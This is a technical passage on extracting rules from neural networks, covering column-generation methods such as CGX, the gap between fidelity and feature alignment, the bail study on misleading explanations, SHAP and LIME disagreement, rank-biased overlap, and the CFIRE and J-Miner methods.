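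A small rule set can also mean that a learner has found nothing. On ILPD, another of the 15 datasets, two of the competing methods returned no rules, which puts every sample in the same class. Their accuracy was 71.5%, compared with 69.6% for column generation.

All of these experiments used true labels. They are good evidence that column generation can find short and accurate classifiers, but they don't test whether its rules explain a network.

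### Shortcuts for larger datasets

The pricing problem is the bottleneck. Röber, Lumadjeng and colleagues (2025) proved in *Rule Generation for Classification* that their version of it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Dash and colleagues consider their exact method feasible for up to a couple of thousand samples and a few hundred yes/no features. Of the five datasets in the CGX experiments, only XOR is clearly that small. For larger datasets, Dash and colleagues use time limits, random sampling and a search that builds rules term by term, so they lose the guarantee of an optimal solution.

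*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) describes a lighter version for AIX360, a software toolkit for explaining AI models. This version replaces the exact pricing step with a beam search, which extends rules one term at a time and keeps only the most promising partial rules at each length. The beam search may fail to find an improving rule even when one exists. In tests, the lighter version did worse than the exact one but better than earlier rule learners.

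A narrow beam could also have the tree's problem with XOR. At the first step, all single terms look about equally useless, so the search may discard the ones it needs.

The lighter version also has no bound $C$. It adds a penalty to the loss instead, and the cost of a rule becomes

$$c_k = \lambda_0 + \lambda_1 \times (\text{number of terms in rule } k)$$

The user chooses $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_1$, unlike the dual variable $\lambda$, which the solver computes. This version also divides the loss by the number of samples. AIX360's documentation, *Directly Interpretable Supervised Explainers*, lists 0.001 as the default for both penalties. A two-term rule then adds 0.003 to the objective, so to be worth including it has to lower the total Hamming loss by more than 3 with 1,000 samples, or by more than 30 with 10,000.

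Penalizing size and bounding it can produce different rule sets. On the four XOR points, rules A and B each lower the scaled loss by 0.25. If the penalty for a two-term rule is below 0.25, the best solution includes both rules, and if it is above 0.25, the best solution is empty. No penalty makes a single rule the only best solution, but a size bound of 5 excludes the pair and allows one rule. Dash and colleagues preferred a bound because it controls size directly.

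Röber and colleagues give every rule a weight instead of either including or excluding it entirely, and the rules vote. To find new rules, they grow ordinary decision trees with the dual variables as sample weights, so that samples the current rules get wrong count more. They keep the leaves whose rules have a negative reduced cost. An earlier version of the paper, by Lumadjeng, Röber and colleagues (2021), gives a second reason for avoiding the exact solution. Rules that are optimal on the training data may fit its noise and do worse on new samples.

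This approach scales well and handles more than two classes, but it brings back the greedy tree that CGX was meant to replace. The linear program still selects which rules get weight, which keeps complexity under control, but it can only use rules generated by a tree. On XOR, the first tree would again find no useful split.

Researchers also use column generation to build whole decision trees without greedy splitting. The pricing problem is difficult there too, and earlier methods solved it with heuristics, according to *Recursive Pricing and Incumbent Subtree Column Generation for Solving Optimal Classification Trees* (2026).

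### From classifier to surrogate: CGX

Hemker and colleagues offer two versions of their explainer. The pedagogical one, CGX-ped, runs column generation on the input features with the network's predictions in place of the true labels:

$$\hat{y}_{ped} = \psi(X, \hat{y}_D)$$

Here $X$ contains the training samples, $\hat{y}_D$ contains the network's predictions for them, and $\psi$ is the intermediate model. $P$ now contains the samples that the network puts in class 1, so the Hamming loss measures disagreement with the network. Since this loss is never smaller than the number of disagreements, fidelity on the $n$ training samples is at least $1 - \text{loss}/n$. The intermediate model has two penalties, again called $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_1$, one on the number of rules and one on the number of terms. Users can add others, such as a penalty on rules for a particular class.

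The decompositional version, CGX-dec, uses the hidden layers to look for corrections to these rules:

1. Start with the rule set from CGX-ped.
2. Mark every training sample on which these rules disagree with the network.
3. For each hidden layer, run column generation on the activations to predict the marks. The result is a set of rules about hidden units that describe where the surrogate goes wrong.
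4. Translate each of these rules into input features. To do this, form many combinations of input terms and choose the one that is true for most nearly the same samples.
5. Add the translated rule only if it raises the surrogate's fidelity.

CGX-dec uses hidden layers only to repair an existing rule set, whereas DeepRED and ECLAIRE use them to build the entire set. In the small XOR network from the previous section, suppose CGX-ped ran with a tight size limit and returned only rule A, which misses the point 01 and has a fidelity of 75%. Unit B in the second hidden layer has an activation of −0.231 at this point, and the nearest values at other points are −0.372 and 0.521. The condition "above −0.372 and at or below −0.231" is therefore true only at 01. The input condition "$x_1 = 0$ AND $x_2 = 1$" is also true only at this point, and adding it to the rule set raises fidelity to 100%.

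Step 4 translates directly to the inputs, as ECLAIRE does, but it searches combinations of terms instead of growing a tree. Terms that look uninformative on their own therefore do not make a conjunction like the one in the example harder to find. The search takes much more computation when there are many features. With 1,000 gene-expression values and nine thresholds for each, there are 18,000 terms and about 162 million pairs, so the algorithm has a parameter that limits the combinations it considers. Hemker and colleagues name CGX's dependence on the number of input features and hidden layers as its main limitation.

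Step 5 makes CGX-dec a fairly safe extension. If the hidden layers contribute nothing useful, the result is the rule set from CGX-ped, and fidelity on the training samples can't fall.

However, these repairs can only recover positives that the surrogate missed. In a rule set that predicts class 1 if any rule applies, a new rule can change a prediction from 0 to 1 but never from 1 to 0, so it can't correct samples to which an existing rule wrongly applies. Hidden-layer rules that detect such errors have no effect on the final rule set.

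### What the design controls

Complexity is the weakness that CGX addresses most directly, because the intermediate model optimises the size of the rule set as well as the loss. A rule has to reduce the loss enough to justify the terms it adds. Near-duplicates rarely do, since the second of two similar rules covers few new samples.

This control is weaker in CGX-dec. The test in step 5 measures only fidelity, so it can admit a long rule that corrects a single sample. In the XOR illustration, the repaired rule set has a complexity of 6, although the original limit was 5. In the published experiments, the repairs added few rules, at most 2.4 on average. Column generation's rule sets are also smaller partly because it writes rules for one class and leaves the other as the default, while ECLAIRE writes rules for both. With this format, a positive prediction is easy to explain because one matching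 rule is enough, but explaining a negative prediction requires checking that every rule fails.

**Stability** improves because the optimum of an integer program, unlike a tree grown split by split, doesn't depend on the solver's search order. If the solver finds a unique optimum, every run on the same network and data returns the same rules. When several rule sets tie, as A and B do when $C = 5$, the result is repeatable only if the solver always breaks ties the same way. Shortcuts such as random sampling and time limits can also make the result less repeatable. Hemker and colleagues report that CGX returned identical rules when only the seed changed, which is evidence about their implementation more than about a mathematical property of column generation.

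The objective does not include **feature alignment**. The pricing problem distinguishes terms only by which samples satisfy them. If two genes are above their thresholds in exactly the same patients, swapping one for the other leaves every $\delta_i$ and the rule's cost unchanged, so the reduced cost is the same whichever gene the network uses. Nair likewise expects column generation to pick one of several highly correlated features arbitrarily. If the genes differ in a few patients, the one the network uses will often fit the network's predictions slightly better, but rounding to a few thresholds can hide the difference.

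Penalising each term in a rule can make this worse. Suppose the network averages two correlated genes. A term for the first gene reproduces most of the network's predictions, and adding the second would correct only a few more. The penalty then favours leaving out the second gene, so the explanation omits an input that the network uses.

The hidden layers don't solve the problem either. CGX uses them to find candidate places to correct the surrogate, but its translation step accepts any combination of inputs that is true for the right samples. In the XOR illustration, the new rule could just as well have used a third input in place of $x_2$ if the two happened to be equal in all the training data. CGX never uses the weights that connect an input to a hidden unit.

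In principle, the formulation could account for feature alignment by giving each term its own penalty, with higher penalties for features on which the network hardly relies. This would require a trustworthy score of the network's reliance on each feature before extraction begins, and that score could then no longer serve as an independent test of the result. CGX does not use such penalties. Hemker and colleagues check feature alignment only after extraction, by comparing a ranking of the features in the rules with the rankings that SHAP and LIME produce for the network.

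## Do the rules rely on the same inputs as the network?

Fidelity measures only how well predictions match, and two models can make the same predictions from different inputs. For example, suppose two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, have the same value in every sample. The network ignores $x_1$ and predicts class 1 whenever $x_2$ is at least 0. The surrogate has a single rule, "IF $x_1 \ge 0$ THEN 1", and predicts class 0 by default.

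| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Occurs in the data? | Network | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| −2 | −2 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | no | 0 | 1 |
| −2 | 2 | no | 1 | 0 |

The rule matches the network on every sample that can occur, so its fidelity is 100%, but it relies on the one feature the network doesn't use. More data wouldn't reveal the mistake, because every new sample would resemble one of the first two rows.

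### Perfect fidelity can still mislead

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, used this pair of models to prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still be potentially misleading. They assume that people judge a model largely by its inputs, expecting it to use some features (desired) and leave out others (prohibited). An explanation is potentially misleading if it would lead such a person to trust a model that they would reject if they knew its real inputs. For the proof, let $x_1$ be desired and $x_2$ prohibited. The rule then looks acceptable and the network is not, although their outputs always agree.

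If two features never differ in ordinary data, it hardly matters which one the rule names when predicting what the network will do on that data. The choice matters once the features start to differ, for instance because a hospital changes how it measures one of them, or because a person changes one in the hope of a different decision. Some people also object to a model's use of race even if another feature would have given the same predictions.

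Real features are rarely identical, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also proved a version for imperfect correlation. Let $L$ be the share of samples on which two models disagree. $B$ is the original model, and $E$ is its best readable explanation. $\epsilon_R$ is the disagreement between $B$ and the best model that uses only acceptable features. $\epsilon_A$ is the extra disagreement that results from also restricting the explanation of that second model to acceptable features. There is then an acceptable-looking explanation $E_+$ with

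$$L(E_+, B) \le L(E, B) + 2\epsilon_R + \epsilon_A$$

The proof swaps the original model for the acceptable one, explains that one, and then swaps back. Each swap adds at most $\epsilon_R$, which is why it appears twice. If $E$ disagrees with the original model on 2% of samples and both $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_A$ are 1%, the total is 5%, so an explanation that hides every prohibited feature can still reach 95% fidelity. The more accurately the other features predict the prohibited ones, as a postcode may predict race, the smaller $\epsilon_R$ becomes.

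### The bail study

Lakkaraju and Bastani then tested whether such explanations fool people. They used records of about 32,000 defendants whom US courts had released on bail, with 37 features each. The task was to predict who would flee or commit another crime. They asked 47 law students which features a model should and shouldn't use. The students most wanted it to exclude race and gender, and to use previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court.

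The "black box" was itself a set of rules, so its inputs were known exactly. It used race and gender, ignored the two desired features, and was right 83% of the time. Lakkaraju and Bastani built three explanations of it, all with similar fidelity. In the main study, 41 of the students each saw either the model or one of the explanations and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

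| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail time and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | included | left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | left out | left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | included | included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | left out | included | 98.2% | 88% |

The students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but it apparently did little to help. With about ten people per group, the exact percentages are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap between 9% and 88%. The study is weaker evidence about ordinary rule extraction, because Lakkaraju and Bastani forced their algorithm to leave out the prohibited features and rewarded it for including the desired ones. They showed how misleading a surrogate with 98% fidelity can be, but not how often an extraction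 method would produce a misleading one by accident.

The remaining six students could query the model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the idea that the problem is accepting a single explanation without checking it.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a customer was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit score. The Court of Justice ruled that companies in the EU must explain such decisions so that people can understand which of their personal data were used. A surrogate whose rules replace an input the network used with a correlated feature would presumably fail this requirement, however high its fidelity.

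### Rudin's objection

Some researchers see the problem as a reason not to use surrogates for important decisions. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, argue that explanation models often depend on different variables than the black box does, because correlated variables are common. In their view, such a model only summarises the black box's predictions and doesn't explain what the black box is doing.

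Their main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica collected the scores of thousands of people and fitted a linear model to imitate them. Race had a statistically significant coefficient even with age and criminal history in the model, so ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depends on race. According to Rudin and Carlson, COMPAS seems to depend on age in a non-linear way, and the evidence that it depends on race disappears once an analysis allows for this. A linear model can't represent a curved age effect, so race, which is correlated with age in the data, presumably made up part of the difference. Unlike the bail explanations, which concealed a model's use of race, this surrogate may have suggested one that didn't exist.

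Rudin and Carlson concede that explanations of black boxes are sometimes useful, as when one shows that a network misclassified an image because it relied on the wrong part of the picture. A better reply is that ProPublica worked under two handicaps that rule extraction usually avoids. Rules with several thresholds on age can follow a curve that a straight line can't. And outsiders had no access to COMPAS, so they couldn't change a defendant's race and see whether the score changed. People who extract rules normally have access to the network and can run this check, so they can find a wrong variable and don't have to give up on surrogates because of it.

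The reply only works if someone does the checking, and reporting fidelity doesn't count as checking. It also doesn't answer another of Rudin and Carlson's arguments, that in many applications a readable model can be about as accurate as the best black box. In those cases, people could use the readable model directly, without a surrogate.

### Explaining the network and explaining the task

A surrogate's variables can make sense for the task without being the ones the network uses, because a network can be right for bad reasons. Rudin and Carlson mention networks for X-ray images that relied on writing that identified the type of X-ray equipment. A surrogate with medically sensible rules would be a bad explanation of such a network, because it would hide the fault.

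Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured how far the two goals can diverge. The experiments used networks that predict numbers, and linear surrogates instead of rules. Fidelity was the share of the variation in the network's output $f$ that the surrogate $g$ reproduces:

$$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - g(x))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$$

On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the surrogate's fidelity to the network was 0.92. Measured the same way against the actual costs, the network scored 0.87 and the surrogate 0.67. Even a plain linear model trained on the actual costs did better than the surrogate, scoring 0.78. The surrogate missed only a small part of the network's behaviour, but that part contained what made the network better than a linear model.

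In a second experiment, on Californian house prices, Eshbaugh trained the models on the middle 80% of incomes and then tested them on the top and bottom 10%. In the top group, fidelity stayed at about 0.65, but the surrogate's errors went from larger than the network's to smaller. In the bottom group, fidelity fell to 0.29. A fidelity score measured on one population may therefore not hold for another.

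To judge feature alignment, researchers therefore need evidence about the network itself, and can't rely on knowledge of the task.

### How SHAP and LIME score a network's inputs

Hemker and colleagues compare the rule set's feature ranking with the rankings that SHAP and LIME produce for the network.

LIME explains one prediction by creating many altered copies of the sample and recording the network's prediction for each. It then fits a linear model to these predictions, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's slopes are the feature scores.

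SHAP starts from the difference between the network's prediction for a sample and its average prediction, and divides this difference among the features:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

The SHAP score $\phi_j$ measures how much the expected prediction changes when the value of feature $j$ is revealed, with the sample's feature values revealed one at a time. This change depends on the order, so SHAP averages it over all possible orders. Both methods score features for individual predictions, so ranking features for the whole network requires combining the scores, usually by averaging their absolute values over many samples.

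LIME and SHAP can rank features differently without either being wrong, because LIME measures how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in each feature, while SHAP measures how much each feature's value moved the prediction away from its average. Suppose a model computes $2x_1 + x_2$, both features are independent with an average of 0, and a sample has $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 3$. LIME's slopes are 2 and 1, so it ranks $x_1$ first. SHAP's scores are 0.2 and 3, so it ranks $x_2$ first.

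### Comparing two rankings

Hemker and colleagues compare the rankings with rank-biased overlap (RBO), which Webber, Moffat and Zobel introduced in 2010. It looks at the first item of each list, then the first two, then the first three, and so on. At each depth $d$, the agreement $A_d$ is the share of items that the two lists have in common down to that point. RBO is a weighted sum of these agreements:

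$$\varphi(S, T, p) = (1-p)\sum_{d \ge 1} p^{\,d-1} A_d$$

The user chooses $p$ between 0 and 1. A small $p$ puts almost all the weight on the top ranks, and a large $p$ spreads it further down. Suppose the rules give the feature ranking $S = x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4$ and the network gives $T = x_2, x_1, x_4, x_5$.

| Depth | Items in common | $A_d$ | Weight at $p = 0.5$ | Weight at $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
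| 1 | none | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | $x_1, x_2$ | 1 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 3 | $x_1, x_2$ | 2/3 | 0.125 | 0.081 |
| 4 | $x_1, x_2, x_4$ | 3/4 | 0.0625 | 0.0729 |

The weighted sum of the agreements is 0.38 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.20 at $p = 0.9$. These scores look low partly because the lists stop at four items. Even two identical lists of four would score only $1 - p^4$, which is 0.94 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.34 at $p = 0.9$. Dividing by these maximums gives 0.41 and 0.58, so the lists now seem more alike at $p = 0.9$, where the disagreement about first place counts for less, instead of at $p = 0.5$. An RBO score for short lists is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both $p$ and whether the score was normalised.

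### What CGX achieved

Hemker and colleagues report that the decompositional version of CGX had a 10 to 20% higher RBO than ECLAIRE on all five of their datasets. This is the main evidence that CGX improves feature alignment.

The CGX paper doesn't state the value of $p$ or whether the scores are normalised. It also doesn't explain how to compute a feature's importance in a rule set, and there are several reasonable ways to do it. Suppose a rule set contains these three rules:

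- a rule about $x_1$ and $x_2$ that applies to 500 samples
- a rule about $x_3$ and $x_4$ that applies to 20
- a rule about $x_3$ and $x_5$ that applies to 10

$x_3$ ranks first by the number of rules that mention each feature, with two rules. If we instead count the samples those rules apply to, $x_1$ and $x_2$ rank first with 500 each, and $x_3$ has only 30. Ranking by rule count also leaves the other four features tied, so it needs a way to break ties.

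Ties and missing features are a serious problem for a method that aims for short rule sets. On the two breast cancer datasets, CGX's rules contained about 22 and 32 terms on average, while the network had about 1,000 inputs. Most features therefore don't appear in the rules, but SHAP and LIME can score all of them. If Hemker and colleagues cut the lists off without normalising, CGX would have been at a disadvantage because its lists are shorter than ECLAIRE's, and the true gain could be larger than the reported one.

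A relative gain is also a poor measure of how good the alignment is, since increases from 0.30 to 0.36 and from 0.75 to 0.90 are both 20%. The paper compares RBO only for CGX-dec and ECLAIRE, so it can't show whether the improvement comes from column generation or from the use of hidden layers. Scores for the pedagogical version of CGX would have helped to separate these two effects.

### A task where the relevant inputs are known

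SHAP and LIME are unnecessary if the relevant features are known in advance, as $x_1$ and $x_2$ are in the XOR task. For each extraction method, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues calculated the share of rules that test each feature.

ECLAIRE's rules very rarely tested any feature other than $x_1$ and $x_2$. In the rule sets from REM-D and DeepRED, a significant fraction of the premises relied heavily on the eight noise features. The fidelity of these rule sets was only about three percentage points lower than ECLAIRE's, so comparing the methods by fidelity alone would not have revealed this large difference in the inputs they used. CGX also did well on this task. Hemker and colleagues note that its rules came close to the exact thresholds that define the labels.

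The test has two gaps. First, it establishes in advance which features matter for the task, but a network could in principle use others. This is a minor concern here because the network couldn't classify nearly every point correctly without relying mostly on $x_1$ and $x_2$, although noise features may have contributed to its few mistakes.

The more important gap is that all ten features in the XOR test are independent. The test can show whether a method adds irrelevant features, but not whether it picks the wrong one of two correlated features. A better test would copy the design of the bail study. Researchers could build a model whose inputs they know, give it data with correlated features, and check which of those features appear in the extracted rules. Neither the CGX paper nor the ECLAIRE paper includes such a test.

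### Are SHAP and LIME a reliable reference?

RBO can only be as good as the ranking it uses for the network. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work, and 21 of them had often seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The researchers also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, practitioners either followed an arbitrary habit, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know.

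Krishna and colleagues also compared six explanation methods, including LIME and a common version of SHAP, on four datasets. For a network trained on seven features of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings on multiple samples. The methods disagreed more on a credit dataset with 20 features, and more still on text, where most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position. If disagreement keeps growing with the number of features, the breast cancer networks with 1,000 inputs are a difficult case for any measure based on SHAP and LIME.

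But SHAP and LIME sometimes agree. Krishna and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two on images, where the features were patches of neighbouring pixels. These comparisons concern single predictions, and averaging over many samples, as Hemker and colleagues do, probably removes some of the disagreement.

Some of the disagreement is also noise. LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same prediction can give different scores. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that LIME's scores varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's. Drawing more samples reduces this noise, but the two methods still measure different things.

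### Correlated features again

Feature alignment matters mainly when features are correlated, which is also when attribution scores are hardest to trust. The two-feature example from the start of the section shows why. The network uses only $x_2$, and both features equal 2, so the prediction is 1. Half of all samples belong to class 1, so the average prediction is 0.5, and SHAP divides the remaining 0.5 between the features.

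To do so, it needs the expected prediction when only one feature's value is known. It can fill in the missing value in two ways. The first treats the features as independent and draws the missing value from all samples. The second draws it only from samples consistent with the known value.

| Known values | Expected prediction, features treated as independent | Expected prediction, correlation respected |
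|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 1 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| **SHAP score of $x_1$** | **0** | **0.25** |
| **SHAP score of $x_2$** | **0.5** | **0.25** |

In the last column, knowing $x_1$ also reveals $x_2$, so $x_1$ gets half the credit although the network ignores it. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) describes the general effect. When features are correlated, conditioning on one changes the distribution of the others, which alters how SHAP assigns contributions. With the version in the last column, the wrong rule about $x_1$ would look exactly as well aligned as a correct rule about $x_2$.

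Treating the features as independent gives the right answer here, but relies on inputs such as $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = -2$, which never occur. Because a network isn't trained on such inputs, its predictions there may be close to arbitrary. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists the independence assumption as a source of distorted SHAP scores, and notes that LIME has a related problem because it may evaluate its linear model far from the training data. The CGX paper doesn't specify which version of SHAP it used.

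Using SHAP and LIME together isn't much of a safeguard. *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (2026) found that their rankings stayed close to each other as correlation increased, but both methods spread credit across the correlated features, so their agreement could reflect this shared tendency rather than what the network does. The same paper found that SHAP ranked whole groups of correlated features correctly once the scores within each group were averaged. Comparing groups would make RBO more dependable, but it wouldn't show which gene in a group the network uses.

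RBO is also unstable when correlated features have nearly equal attribution scores, because a tiny difference in those scores can swap the features' ranks. If two lists of four features are identical except that the first two places are swapped, the normalised RBO falls from 1 to 0.47 at $p = 0.5$, and to 0.71 at $p = 0.9$.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that a better ranking method can't fix this, at least when people retrain the model. They require a ranking to reflect the model, stay the same after retraining, and order all features without ties. If two features carry the same information, one training run can produce a model that relies more on the first, and another run can produce an equally good model that relies more on the second. The ranking must then change between the runs, misdescribe one of the models, or declare a tie. They found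 unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

This result concerns retraining, so it doesn't show that SHAP is wrong about any one network. It does affect how to read the CGX experiments, which used a newly trained network for each split of the data. The right ranking may differ between these networks, so each rule set should be compared with its own network. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 models, which makes the ranking stable. That average would be the wrong reference for a surrogate, because it describes a family of networks and the rules are supposed to explain only one.

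### Other ways to measure feature alignment

The simplest alternative to RBO is top-$k$ overlap, the share of features that appear among the first $k$ of both lists. Krishna and colleagues define it along with five other measures, based on what the data scientists they interviewed regarded as disagreement. Applied to the lists $x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4$ and $x_2, x_1, x_4, x_5$, the options give very different impressions:

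| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Top-4 overlap | 0.75 |
| Share of feature pairs among $x_1$ to $x_4$ in the same order | 0.67 |
| Normalised RBO, $p = 0.9$ | 0.58 |
| Normalised RBO, $p = 0.5$ | 0.41 |
| Share of the top 4 in exactly the same position | 0 |

Top-$k$ overlap is easy to understand and is unaffected by swaps within the top $k$, which is an advantage when correlated features are nearly tied. But the result depends on $k$. For these lists, it is 0 at $k = 1$ and 1 at $k = 2$. Krishna and colleagues also propose measures of whether a feature pushes the prediction in the same direction in both explanations. RBO does not account for direction, so a rule that tests the right feature in the wrong direction would count as aligned, although its fidelity would usually be poor.

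All of these measures still need an attribution method for the network and a separate importance score for the rules. A permutation test avoids this. It shuffles the values of one feature across the samples, leaves the rest alone, and counts how many predictions change. Researchers can apply it to the network and the rule set in the same way and compare the results feature by feature. For the two identical features, with values that follow a normal distribution around 0, the outcome is easy to calculate:

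| Model | Predictions that change when $x_1$ is shuffled | Predictions that change when $x_2$ is shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that uses only $x_1$ | 50% | 0% |
| Network that uses only $x_2$ | 0% | 50% |
| Network that uses the sum of both | 25% | 25% |

The test detects the wrong rule. It also detects a rule set that includes only one of two features when the network uses both, an error that CGX's penalty on terms can encourage. However, shuffling creates combinations of features that never occur, a weakness the test shares with SHAP when SHAP treats features as independent.

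The most direct check is to change one of two correlated features for a single sample, hold the other fixed, and see whether the network and the rules respond alike. This answers the kind of question people ask about their own case, and the Court of Justice suggested that it may be enough to tell them to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. The check can also stay closer to realistic data than shuffling does. If patients with similar values of $x_2$ have values of $x_1$ between 3 and 5, the test can keep $x_1$ within that range.

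The stronger the correlation, the narrower this range becomes. If the features are identical, the range disappears and no realistic input can distinguish the rule from the network. The network's weights can sometimes show whether it uses a feature. If every weight leading out of $x_1$ is zero, the network can't be using $x_1$, and any rule that tests it is misaligned. A non-zero weight doesn't prove that the network uses $x_1$, since later layers may cancel its effect.

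## Can rules be built from the evidence a network uses?

The checks in the previous section all take place after extraction. An extraction method can also examine the network while building the rules and include only variables that the network appears to use. Three recent methods do this with different kinds of evidence. CFIRE takes its features from attribution scores, J-Miner takes its variables from a language model's hidden layers, and MechaRule looks for neurons whose removal changes the model's behavior.

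### CFIRE: features chosen by attribution

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025), in *CFIRE*, start from explanations of single predictions. Their method works with any attribution method that marks which features mattered for a given sample. It handles one class at a time:

1. Take the samples that the network puts in this class, and list the important features of each.
2. Find combinations of features that are important together in many of these samples.
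3. For each combination, draw boxes in those features only. A box gives every feature in the combination a range and leaves all other features free, so it is a rule such as "IF age > 50 AND age ≤ 70 AND blood pressure > 140".
4. Select boxes by greedy set cover, which keeps adding the box that covers the most samples not yet covered.

Step 2 uses closed frequent itemset mining, a technique known from the analysis of shopping baskets. A set of features is frequent if at least a minimum number of samples contain it. It is closed if adding any further feature would lose some of those samples. Müller and colleagues illustrate this with five features, *a* to *e*, and the following six samples give the same result as their example:

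| Sample | Important features |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, d, e |
| 2 | b, c, e |
| 3 | a, b, d, e |
| 4 | a, b, c, e |
| 5 | a, b, c, d, e |
| 6 | b, c, d |

If a set has to occur in at least three samples, 19 sets are frequent, but only seven are closed: *b* (six samples), *be* (five), *bc*, *bd* and *abe* (four each), and *bce* and *abde* (three each). The set *a* is not closed because *b* and *e* are important in every sample where *a* is, so the more specific set *abe* covers the same four samples. Each of the other 11 sets is also contained in a more specific set that covers the same samples.

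CGX penalizes terms, so it can drop one of two correlated genes that a network uses. In CFIRE, however, if both genes are important in exactly the same patients, any closed set that contains one also contains the other.

The approach still depends on accurate attributions. In the earlier example with two identical features, CFIRE would correctly build its rules from $x_2$ alone if it used the version of SHAP that treats features as independent. With the version that accounts for correlation, every candidate set would also include $x_1$, which the network ignores.

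### Fifty networks per dataset

Most rule-extraction experiments use one network per dataset, or a handful. Müller and colleagues trained 50 small networks on each of 14 datasets, 700 in total. Equally accurate networks can rely on different features, so a method that explains one well may fail on another, which a test on a single network can't reveal.

The reported F1 scores combine precision (the share of samples assigned to a class that belong to it) with recall (the share of the class's samples that the rules find). They measure agreement with the network's predictions, so they serve as a measure of fidelity. A follow-up paper, *Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), breaks down the original method's results by attribution method. It covers LIME, a common version of SHAP, and integrated gradients, which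 adds up the network's gradients along a path from a neutral input to the sample. The table shows the results for five of the datasets and the average over all 14.

| Dataset | F1, SHAP | F1, LIME | F1, integrated gradients | Rules, SHAP | Rules, LIME | Rules, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beans | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 37.1 | 36.3 | 27.2 |
| HELOC (credit) | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 23.3 | 8.4 | 10.5 |
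| Ionosphere | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| Vehicle | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 22.1 | 20.9 | 17.3 |
| Wine | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 15.6 | 12.7 | 10.7 |

The rule sets are short, and on about half of the datasets they imitate the network well. Müller and colleagues also report high precision and an improved runtime. But on Vehicle, where the networks had an average accuracy of 79%, the rules imitated them poorly with all three attribution methods. CFIRE also builds the rules for each class separately, so rules for different classes can apply to the same sample. With SHAP, this happened for 79% of the HELOC samples. CFIRE then uses the rule that was most accurate during extraction, and a later version prunes some of the conflicting rules.

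Attribution methods often disagree, and the Wine results show that the choice between them can matter a great deal, although the rules were extracted from only 36 samples. A user can build one rule set from each attribution method and keep the one with the highest F1. This is a sensible way to find rules that imitate the network well, but a high F1 doesn't show that the attributions are right.

Müller and colleagues also measured how far the features in the rules agree with the attributions. As a test of feature alignment, this is partly circular, because CFIRE picked the features from those attributions. The two can still disagree, since the set-cover step may discard boxes, and a low score would therefore indicate a problem. A high score mostly confirms that the algorithm worked as designed. A permutation test on the network and the rules would be a more independent check.

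### J-Miner: variables read from the hidden layers

CFIRE needs inputs that mean something on their own, such as a patient's age, unlike the numbers a language model receives. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore take their variables from inside the model and label them with words. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, as a separate classifier for each of six yes/no tasks, such as detecting spam or sarcasm.

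To find words for the hidden states, they use the Jacobian lens, a tool from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). A language model has a vocabulary of words and word fragments, and its last step turns the final hidden state into a score for each of them. The lens applies this last step to earlier layers:

$$r_{\ell,p}(x) = U\,\text{Norm}\big(J_\ell\,h_{\ell,p}(x)\big)$$

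Here $h_{\ell,p}(x)$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $p$ in the text. The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how a small change at that layer alters the final layer on average, and Gao and colleagues estimated it on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. $\text{Norm}$ is the model's usual rescaling step, and $U$ converts the result into one score per vocabulary entry.

J-Miner keeps the three highest-scoring entries at each position in ten of the layers. The variable "hate" is true for a text if "hate" is among these entries anywhere. Gao and colleagues exclude words that name the task or its classes, such as "toxic", and entries that occur in fewer than 3% of the texts. They rank the rest by how differently they behave in the two classes:

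$$\Delta(v) = |\pi_1(v) - \pi_0(v)|$$

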